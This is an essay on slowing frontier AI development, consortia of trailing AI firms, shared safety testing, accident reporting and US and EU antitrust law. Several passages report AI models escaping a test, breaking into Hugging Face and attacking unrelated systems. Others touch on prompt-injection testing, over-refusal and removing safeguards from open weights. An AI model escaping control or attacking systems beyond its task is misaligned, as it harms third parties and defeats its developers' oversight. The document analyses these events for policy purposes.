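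Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
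- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law made coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

According to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026), the heads of several other large AI companies supported the call. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that some AI users responded by suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to restrain competition.

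The first firm number came on 30 November, when Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

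Both measures go further than Anthropic's framework requires of a company with close rivals. The pause in releases could be expensive, which makes it better evidence of restraint than an essay. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier and had lost little by the time of the announcement. A pause also brings a competitive advantage, because followers can't distil a model they can't use.

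In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that Anthropic's success contributes to the race. He believes a leading company can persuade others to adopt better safety practices, partly because they compete for the same staff, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race on capability as well as safety. Amodei concedes that a company can have some of the same good influence from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front. If Mowshowitz is right, leaders speed up their rivals as well as responding to them, so stopping consortia from forming would remove only part of the pressure to race.

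### Would slowing down protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leaders want to slow the race because they are winning it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A trailing company might reasonably object, since it is trying to reduce the leaders' commercial advantage.

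Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the rule. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and every developer agrees to halve its speed. The follower then needs twelve months to reach the leader's current position. The gap in capability stays the same, but the leader keeps its best customers for longer. Expensive tests and audits can also favour leaders, which have more revenue to pay for them. In its framework, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, though a consortium might become too large to qualify.

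A rule that applies only to frontier models has the opposite effect, because a follower whose new model only matches the leaders' existing models wouldn't need to wait and could use the time to catch up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and less in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. If Moonshot kept its own pace, Anthropic could lose most of that lead by waiting.

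Häggström doesn't think Anthropic is giving up too much. He compares its promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving towards a cliff in fog. Amodei has also proposed a legal limit, under which a developer might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A single wait of that length would be nearly as long as Kimi's whole lag, so a leader that slowed down this much would have a greater need for its followers to slow down too.

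Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches a similar conclusion based on how long safety research takes. He expects that making very powerful AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants American companies to pause as soon as possible to show that they are serious, then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have them resume as slowly as they could without losing, so the speed of the closest Chinese follower would set the minimum speed of the American leaders.

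## Can a consortium spread safety standards among its members?

If the closest follower sets the leaders' minimum speed, that follower's caution matters. A consortium could make several followers more careful at once by testing a shared model for all of them, agreeing on common tests, attaching conditions to computing power, sharing accident reports, or expelling members that break its rules. Second-tier firms and their suppliers have begun to share safety tools, but there is no public sign that any consortium requires its members to use them.

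Askell and colleagues list five conditions for cooperation that can help judge these methods: firms trust each other, they all gain if everyone is careful, they all lose if nobody is, a firm loses little by being careful alone, and a firm gains little by cutting corners alone. A catch-up consortium will find it hardest to limit what a careful firm loses, because even if every member follows the rules, each still competes with the leaders and with independent followers such as Moonshot, which don't have to follow them.

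### One base model, tested once

Members that build on the same base model can test it together. They have a reason to comply, because the testing comes with a model they want anyway and doesn't put any of them behind the others.

Suppose five firms each train a base model with a dangerous flaw, and testing misses such a flaw one time in five. If the firms test separately, the chance that at least one flawed model reaches customers is 67 per cent. If they instead share one flawed model and test it once, the chance falls to 20 per cent, but if the test misses the flaw, all five firms sell products with it. Sharing is safer if one dangerous product could cause a catastrophe, but five different models are safer if the main worry is many services failing in the same way at once. The firms could also combine their testing budgets and miss fewer flaws.

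This method can fail when members adapt the base model to their own products, because the later training may weaken its protections or add abilities that the original tests never covered. Each finished product therefore needs its own tests. Members of the Nemotron Coalition also keep building separate models, which tests of Nemotron don't cover.

Members could share safety training as well as tests. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how the company, which sells training data, tried to make two of Nvidia's open models safer. The table's first three rows cover Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and the last two cover Nemotron 3.5 Bolt.

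| What Scale measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score on 500 dangerous requests, with step-by-step reasoning (lower is better) | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| The same score without reasoning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Over-refusal score on 500 similar but harmless requests, with reasoning (lower is better) | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Requests to profile people by traits such as religion that the model declined | 8% | 59% |
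| Planted instructions to waste computing that the model ignored | 47% | 93% |

The training against profiling took 27 hours of chip time, costing about $186, though preparing the test and the data must have cost much more. Afterwards, Bolt still completed 99.8 per cent of the lawful versions of the same tasks. So a small firm could afford to apply safety training that someone else had designed, and would give up little by doing so. But Scale produced these results itself, and Bolt still complied with about two in five profiling requests.

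### A common test, and Model Risk Bench

Askell and colleagues point out that companies may disagree about whether one of them has broken a promise to be careful. A company can also neglect safety without realising it. A shared test reduces both problems because members can compare their results.

Second-tier firms now have a set of tests they could adopt. In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft published a list of the risks businesses face when they use open-weight models, and ways to measure those risks. Nvidia released Model Risk Bench on 1 December. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控：英伟达推出Model Risk Bench模型风险评估套件* (2026), it combines common definitions of risk, tests, and training methods for fixing the weaknesses the tests find. Cisco contributed tools for checking code, protecting personal information and tracing where a model came from. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models,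 and Nvidia are developing a monitor that looks for harmful intent in a model's internal activity.

Customers give developers a reason to use these tests. A bank choosing between two open models would probably prefer the one with good published results, and that preference adds to the shared upside of careful work. But Nvidia presents Model Risk Bench as help for businesses and developers, and its announcement doesn't make the tests a condition of joining the Nemotron Coalition.

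GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models* reports that members contribute evaluations to Nemotron. Nvidia's announcements don't describe any safety duties for members, although private agreements might include some. A member could apparently help test Nemotron thoroughly and then release its own model without any safety tests.

A common test would bind members only if it had a minimum score, a rule for what happens when a model scores below it, and someone other than the developer to run it. Without these, a firm can publish only its good results or train its model on questions like those in the test.

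The choice of tests also matters, because a consortium could score well on risks its customers care about and learn little about the ones that would matter most in a race. The four risks Scale worked on were dangerous requests, profiling, wasted computing and users' overreliance on a model's answers. They did not include the risk that an AI agent escapes its developer's control, which is a large part of why the leaders want to slow down.

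The firms may also disagree about which models need the strictest tests. In the risk framework it began applying in August 2025, Nvidia said it was not then developing frontier models (NVIDIA, 2025). It now advertises "frontier accuracy" for Nemotron 4 Super. Nvidia promised to review the framework regularly, and a model built to catch up with the frontier would be a good reason for a review.

### Conditions on computing power

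A consortium that buys chips for its members could demand safety test results before delivering the next batch. This requirement would apply before a dangerous model was finished, whereas most testing rules apply only when a model is released. It would also reduce the advantage of skipping tests, because a firm that did so would have fewer chips to race with.

Members will leave a consortium if its safety requirements cost them more than membership is worth. Suppose a startup pays $20 million for computing power through the consortium and would pay $25 million elsewhere. If the required tests cost more than $5 million, the startup saves money by leaving. The consortium can demand more when chips are so scarce that the startup couldn't get them elsewhere at a reasonable price.

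Amp is the obvious place to try this, but its fact sheet lists no such conditions. Amp also has a reason to avoid them, because cutting off a startup that its venture arm had backed could reduce the value of its own investment. An independent evaluator would be better placed to decide whether a startup had met the conditions, and Amp could promise in advance to follow the evaluator's decision.

Records of chip use can show how much computing a startup has done but not whether it looked carefully for dangerous behaviour, so someone would also have to examine the model itself.

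### Reports of accidents

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and repelled the attacker. The attacker's identity was unknown until OpenAI revealed it a week later.

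Other developers would want to know quickly how that model escaped, since theirs might do the same. But the company with the most information to share also has the most to lose by sharing it. Suppose ten firms have one accident each. A firm that reports its accident loses 2 through embarrassment and lost business, and its report is worth 0.5 to each of the other nine. If everyone reports, each firm gains 4.5 and loses 2, but a firm that keeps quiet while the others report gains 4.5 and loses nothing.

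A consortium could reduce the harm firms face from reporting accidents by keeping the reports confidential, or it could share reports only with firms that report their own accidents. Restricting access this way works badly if nobody can tell whether a firm that reports no accidents had none or hid them. Outside evaluators with access to internal records could tell the difference.

Companies can share warnings about attackers much more easily than they can admit their own errors. The leaders already exchange information about attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum, where each can present itself as a victim. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July with more than 30 companies, also deals mostly with outside threats. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the members' plans to fix and disclose software weaknesses using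 open technology. This work could make AI products more secure without revealing whether any member had skipped a safety test.

### The threat of expulsion

In the earlier payoff table for racing, a firm always earns 1 more by hurrying than by being careful. The threat of expulsion changes its choice only if the expected loss is greater than 1. An expelled firm must therefore lose more than 2 if the consortium catches half of all cheats, and more than 4 if it catches a quarter. A firm's entire payoff from hurrying while its rival is careful is 4.

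Expulsion from the Nemotron Coalition would probably harm a firm far less than that. The firm would lose its influence over the model and its contact with Nvidia's engineers, but could still download Nemotron like anyone else. Losing access to Amp's chips would do more harm, especially in the middle of a training run.

The threat is also weakest against the members whose behaviour matters most, those that have nearly caught up with the leaders, because they need the consortium less and are more valuable to it. Smaller penalties, such as a delay in receiving the next shared model, might be more believable because the other members would lose less by imposing them. Any penalty that shuts out a competitor could also raise antitrust questions.

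### How nuclear operators police one another

American nuclear companies have policed one another for more than forty years. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years, and the teams include experienced staff from other companies. It grades the plants, keeps the grades confidential and tells the companies' chief executives how they compare.

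Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and regulators against every reactor in the country, so the operators had a strong shared interest in preventing one. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called his 1994 book on the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the law also requires every reactor operator to contribute, now by more than $100 million per reactor.

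Insurers also put pressure on individual companies. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. A poorly run plant therefore costs its owner more to insure even if it never has an accident. The jointly owned insurer that one expert proposed for AI developers would work in much the same way.

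The government regulator mattered at least as much as peer pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the improvements it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly condemned the owner's management. With the idle plant costing the company money, the peer pressure worked, and in early 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early.

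Askell and colleagues suggest that this link to a regulator may explain why INPO has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Responsible Care had no comparable agreement with a government body that could monitor it and punish offenders. A 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were improving their environmental record more slowly than other chemical companies, so membership may have made some firms look more careful than they were.

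Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI firms lack. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor safely. Second-tier AI firms often sell to the same customers. They can share safety methods more easily than capability methods, but the two overlap, since training that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

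A serious AI accident might create a similar sense of shared danger if customers and governments blamed the whole industry. If they blamed only the developer responsible, its rivals might gain. To become as strong as INPO without waiting for an accident, a consortium would have to persuade insurers or a regulator to reward good results and punish bad ones.

### Will two groups write rival standards?

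The leading firms are trying to build something closer to INPO, but without the second-tier firms. Their Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now plan a stronger body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting accidents and certifying auditors.

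The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA has power because brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, it can fine or ban them, and a government agency oversees it. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information reported that they now plan to start without government oversight by early 2027 at the latest. They haven't explained how they would enforce their standards.

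Second-tier firms have reason to be suspicious of safety standards set by the leading labs. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the safety authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic isn't expected to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models in its first round, though it could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would then have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to those labs having the power to set them.

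Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance looks like the other side of this division. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* that the three leaders are not members. Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral belong to both the alliance and the Nemotron Coalition. In September Nvidia handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. Neutral management might make it easier for the leaders to join.

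| Body | Companies involved | Purpose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Shared safety work and warnings about threats | Voluntary |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Standards for tests, accident reports and auditors | Not yet decided |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia, Microsoft, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and others | Open tools for AI security | No known penalties |
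| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Independent audits and internal controls | Voluntary |

The division looks less complete in the last row. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that the six companies signed with President Trump at the end of September. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) adds that the plan covers oversight by company boards. Several of the same companies had been working together on security long before. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Cohere belonged to the Coalition for Secure AI when it began in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). Microsoft is in both the leaders' forum and Nvidia's alliance.

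So far the two groups do different jobs, so a developer could use the alliance's security tools and also meet the authority's testing standards. They would become rivals if the alliance or a consortium began certifying models as safe to release. A developer could then choose the cheaper certificate, and customers who couldn't tell the certificates apart would reward it. The joint commitment offers one way to avoid this. If all six companies need independent audits, they could agree on who is qualified to perform them, even if they still disagreed about the pace of development.

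Industry leaders disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the fear of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", while Amodei wants to slow the whole industry down. Askell and colleagues warn that such disagreement makes cooperation harder, because less worried companies see less harm in breaking an agreement and the others expect them to break it. Common tests could narrow the disagreement, but only if both sides agreed beforehand which results would count as evidence of danger.

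### Rules after the weights are public

A consortium loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. It can't recall the model or stop users from training the safeguards away. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get around safeguards by wording their requests cleverly. A company that keeps its weights private can block a dangerous customer, watch for misuse and correct a flaw for everyone at once, but nobody can do this for copies running on other people's machines.

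If 27 hours of chip time can teach a model to refuse more requests, as Scale's results suggest, training it to refuse fewer is unlikely to take much more. The consortium could expel a member that did this, but the altered model would remain in circulation.

Supporters of open models reply that outsiders can study them more thoroughly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open models with greater transparency and wider testing by people who try to make them misbehave, but warns that they also bring risks. Rudzicz, Pelrine and colleagues similarly find that open weights help research but make risks harder to manage. Outside researchers need a model's weights to use a monitor like Goodfire's, which reads the model's internal activity. Hugging Face's experience also supports openness, since an open model helped it when closed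 ones refused. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that open models give defenders greater visibility and control.

These benefits are real, but they don't restore the power to enforce a rule. If an outside researcher finds a serious flaw a month after release, the developer can fix it in the next version, but people who want the flaw can keep the old one. The consortium could get much of the benefit at less risk by giving outside researchers the weights a few weeks before publishing them. Members would have to accept the delay, which is hardest when a competing open model is about to appear.

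### The safety record of second-tier firms

Independent graders have rated the leaders' safety practices above those of the second tier. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba received a D or D−. Part of the difference reflects how much the companies publish about their safety work, so a careful but secretive firm could score badly. The grades are also a year old, and the index didn't cover Mistral or any other member of the Nemotron Coalition.

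Their releases in 2025 differed in a similar way. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. They may have tested the models privately, but nobody outside the companies could check.

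OpenAI's standard has its own weakness, because it shifts with what other developers release. If every developer may release a model 5 per cent more dangerous than the last one, the danger doubles after about fifteen releases. A consortium that adopted the leaders' standards would have the same problem. An OpenAI model also attacked Hugging Face despite the leaders' better grades, and accidents during testing result partly from working with more capable models.

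Second-tier models do not have to be less safe than leading ones. With its extra training, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did better on Scale's test of dangerous requests than many leading models, both open and closed. The test covers only one kind of misuse, and Scale designed both the test and some of the training, so the comparison favors Nemotron. Still, the result suggests that followers' poor safety record is due more to their priorities than to a lack of ability, and a consortium can change its members' priorities more easily than it can supply talent.

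## Does competition law treat speeding up and slowing down alike?

A consortium can change its members' priorities only through agreements between competitors, which competition law limits. American law makes it fairly easy for trailing firms to build a model together, but they take a much greater legal risk if they agree to hold their models back.

Two agreements between the same five second-tier firms show the difference. In the first, they train one model together. In the second, they keep their separate models, and each promises not to release a new one until it passes a common set of safety tests.

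### The rule of reason and per se illegality

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Michael Carrier, a law professor, found that 97 per cent of rule-of-reason cases decided between 1999 and 2009 ended at the first step.

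When an agreement is per se illegal, a court skips all of these steps. For price fixing and a few other kinds of agreement, it asks only whether the companies made the agreement, and their reasons don't matter. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are normally per se illegal. Output can include developing and releasing products, so the second agreement might be illegal however sensible the tests were.

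A successful antitrust plaintiff normally receives three times its losses. It can collect the full amount from any one of the companies involved, which then has no right to make the others pay a share. If customers lost $200 million because five firms delayed their models, one of them, even a startup, could owe the full $600 million.

### Legal help for joint research

The first agreement would almost certainly fall under the rule of reason. If none of the five firms could build a competitive model alone, their joint model would give customers a new alternative to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

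Two American statutes reduce the remaining risk. *Public Law 98-462* (1984) protected joint research at a time when American chip and computer makers were worried about Japanese consortia. The *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* extended that protection to joint production, to strengthen American competitiveness. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. In the example above, the most anyone could owe would fall from $600 million to $200 million.

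Notification is simple, and the members don't need permission to start. Within 90 days of signing, they send the agencies their names and the venture's purpose, and the agencies publish a notice. Sematech used this procedure in the 1980s.

Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the law covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information. Training a model easily fits that description. Selling access to the finished model may count as production, which the law protects only if the venture's main production facilities are in the United States. A consortium that ran its model from France might therefore not qualify for that part of the protection.

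Until December 2024, companies could also rely on guidelines that the two agencies had published in 2000. These described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals had the resources and incentive to develop a close substitute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are three such rivals, so the five firms would have qualified. The leaders would have had more trouble qualifying if they had pooled their research, because they would have needed to show that three followers met the same test.

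The agencies withdrew the guidelines for omitting important court decisions and not addressing newer technologies such as AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had voted against the withdrawal and later complained that it left "millions of businesses in the dark". On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines and invited comments until 24 April. They were still working on a new version in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The guidelines had never bound the courts, and the statutes remain in force, so a consortium that trains a model together has lost some reassurance but very little legal protection.

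The European Union has a similar rule. Under a 2023 regulation, competitors may do joint research without individual approval if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent when they sign the agreement. All members must have access to the final results. If they also sell the results jointly, the exemption lasts for seven years after the first sale. The regulation is based on the idea that cooperation works best when members contribute complementary skills and assets (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Japanese patent evidence only partly supports this idea, since consortia there did better when their members worked on similar technologies.

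### What could still make a pool illegal

A high combined market share would remove the automatic protection in Europe and make harm easier to prove in the United States. If each of the five firms has 4 per cent of all sales of general-purpose AI models, their combined share is 20 per cent, which is within both the old American limit and the European one. But a court might decide that customers who want an American open-weight model wouldn't accept anything else. In that narrower market, the five firms could have most of the sales.

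Sharing prices is also legally risky. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, the current version of the two American statutes, does not protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales unless the venture reasonably needs that information. Members might have to reveal training costs to split a bill, but they would rarely need to know what the others charge customers.

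The Justice Department has taken a strict view of such exchanges. In early 2026 it filed statements in two lawsuits over data-sharing services, one used by turkey producers and the other by makers of frozen potatoes. According to Arnold & Porter, the department argued that sharing information can break the law even if nobody agrees on a price, and even if a third party combines the figures first. Companies can also act together illegally by sharing information in the expectation that others will do the same. An AI consortium that exchanged release dates and training plans would have to take that argument seriously. Unfortunately, those details would help its members trust one another to be careful.

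The protection under the 1993 statute, *Public Law 103-42*, doesn't cover rules that restrict a member's outside activities unless the venture reasonably requires them. It also doesn't cover agreements about what members produce outside the venture. A consortium that let its members keep training their own models would therefore face less legal risk than one that made them stop. This discourages merging several projects into one, the kind of pooling most likely to calm a race. The European exemption is more flexible, since it lets members agree not to do competing research in the same field during the joint project, provided they are free to resume afterwards.

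A dominant supplier could raise competition concerns even if the members were small. American law separately prohibits a company from using unfair methods to gain or keep a monopoly. Felstead notes reports that the Justice Department is investigating Nvidia over its business practices. The Nemotron Coalition's public terms do not require members to use only Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia demanded that, or gave members scarce chips ahead of equally good customers, a rival chip maker could argue that the coalition was a way of shutting it out.

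Amp's shared buying raises the opposite concern, that buyers acting together could force a supplier's prices too low. A former American guideline for hospitals and doctors, which lawyers often applied to other industries, offers a rough test. It treated joint buying as safe if the group bought less than 35 per cent of the product and the purchases cost each member less than 20 per cent of its revenue. Amp buys a tiny part of the world's compute, so it would easily meet the first condition. Its members might fail the second, because compute is one of the largest costs of building AI. Sharing a large cost makes it easier for competitors to predict one another's prices. The agencies withdrew this guideline too, in 2023.

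### Why a promise to delay is riskier

The second agreement restricts what each firm sells. The research statutes exclude such restrictions, so the firms can't reduce their possible liability by filing a notification, and it stays at $600 million in the example.

Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. His example is a scheme designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that shows dangerous capabilities, warns the other developers, who pause work on similar models, and resumes once it has fixed the problem. If each firm decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct promise between the firms, but one firm's failed test still delays another firm's product.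 A binding promise between the firms carries the most legal risk.

To work, a pause needs commitments, warnings, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that all of these would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement. A consortium that followed the previous section's advice on enforcement would therefore create much of the evidence against it.

The companies might also be unable to defend the pause on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that cheap bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to make an exception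 for their profession. AI firms would be making much the same argument if they defended a pause by saying that competition had become too dangerous.

Public statements can also create some risk. According to Arnold & Porter, the Justice Department's view is that companies can act together illegally when one invites the others to do something and they accept. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had described on an investor call the terms on which it would end a price war. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did the same. That statement was about safety, but a plaintiff could still call it an invitation. The AI users who sued four companies over the calls for pacing would have to show more than similar public statements, since the Supreme Court requires facts that suggest a real agreement.

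Fear of such lawsuits already seems to limit cooperation. In testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Startups may be more cautious because they have fewer lawyers. But antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for companies that dislike cooperating. Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

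### How a court might allow a delay

Courts are supposed to reserve per se illegality for practices that they know from experience are almost always harmful, and no court has experience of a pause in AI development. The Supreme Court case that Felstead quotes on output limits, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), also shows that such limits aren't always illegal per se. The Court remarked that they usually are, but it applied the rule of reason because college sports teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on some restrictions. The NCAA, which had imposed the limits on its member colleges, still lost.

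Under the rule of reason, the five firms would do better to argue that shared tests help competition. In the engineers' case, the Court accepted that professional standards can sometimes help competition. Many customers can't tell a careful AI model from a rushed one. If they trust models that have passed a common test, they may buy from small developers they would otherwise avoid. A court could weigh that benefit. Protecting bystanders from a dangerous model may be far more important, but it is much harder to fit into the legal test.

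Antitrust experts disagree about how much cooperation on safety current law allows. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one anonymous contributor thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation on safety. Another objected that courts shouldn't weigh other kinds of benefit against harm to competition, and doubted that the engineers' case allowed them to. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

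Companies can already write safety standards together, if they do it fairly. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared that a fire-safety code would approve cheaper plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and the proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust law, but recognised that private standards can benefit competition when experts base them on merit and the procedure prevents biased members from taking control. A consortium could publish its tests, admit outside experts and let each member decide whether to adopt the results.

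The five firms could also combine the two agreements. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a genuine joint venture between two oil companies was not price fixing between competitors when it set the price of its own petrol. By the same reasoning, a consortium that owns a joint model can probably decide when to release it, as a single company could, and can hold it back until it passes every test. The members would face legal risk only if they extended that promise to models they built separately. A consortium therefore has a legal advantage over a loose group of rivals, but only for the shared model.

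A supplier such as Amp could also set safety conditions on its own. Courts judge conditions between a supplier and its customers under the rule of reason. But if the startups chose the conditions together and used Amp to enforce them on one another, a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement between competitors.

Government involvement offers more protection. Companies may jointly lobby for a law that slows them all down, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. They can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, but according to Just Security, a reply often takes months and doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives members a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to organise medical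 supplies during the pandemic, but using it to hold back a product would be much less familiar.

### When carmakers held back cleaner cars

Judges and regulators have good reasons to distrust competitors who cooperate for the public's benefit. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog. The carmakers had researched pollution controls together since 1953 and shared the patents free of charge since 1955, which should have helped every company clean up its cars sooner.

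The department alleged that the carmakers had used the arrangement to avoid competing on clean air. According to its complaint, they agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 model year before fitting a device that captured engine fumes to cars sold outside California, though some of them had been willing to fit it a year earlier. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That summer the state approved four devices made by other companies, and the carmakers then found they could install controls on the 1966 models. They denied the charges and settled later in 1969 without admitting guilt.

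A European case followed the same pattern. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing what the companies had done. Engineers from the three companies had met regularly to discuss systems that spray a liquid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove harmful gases. The systems could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but from 2009 to 2014 the companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, so that each knew the others wouldn't try to exceed the requirement. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck and joint work on software.

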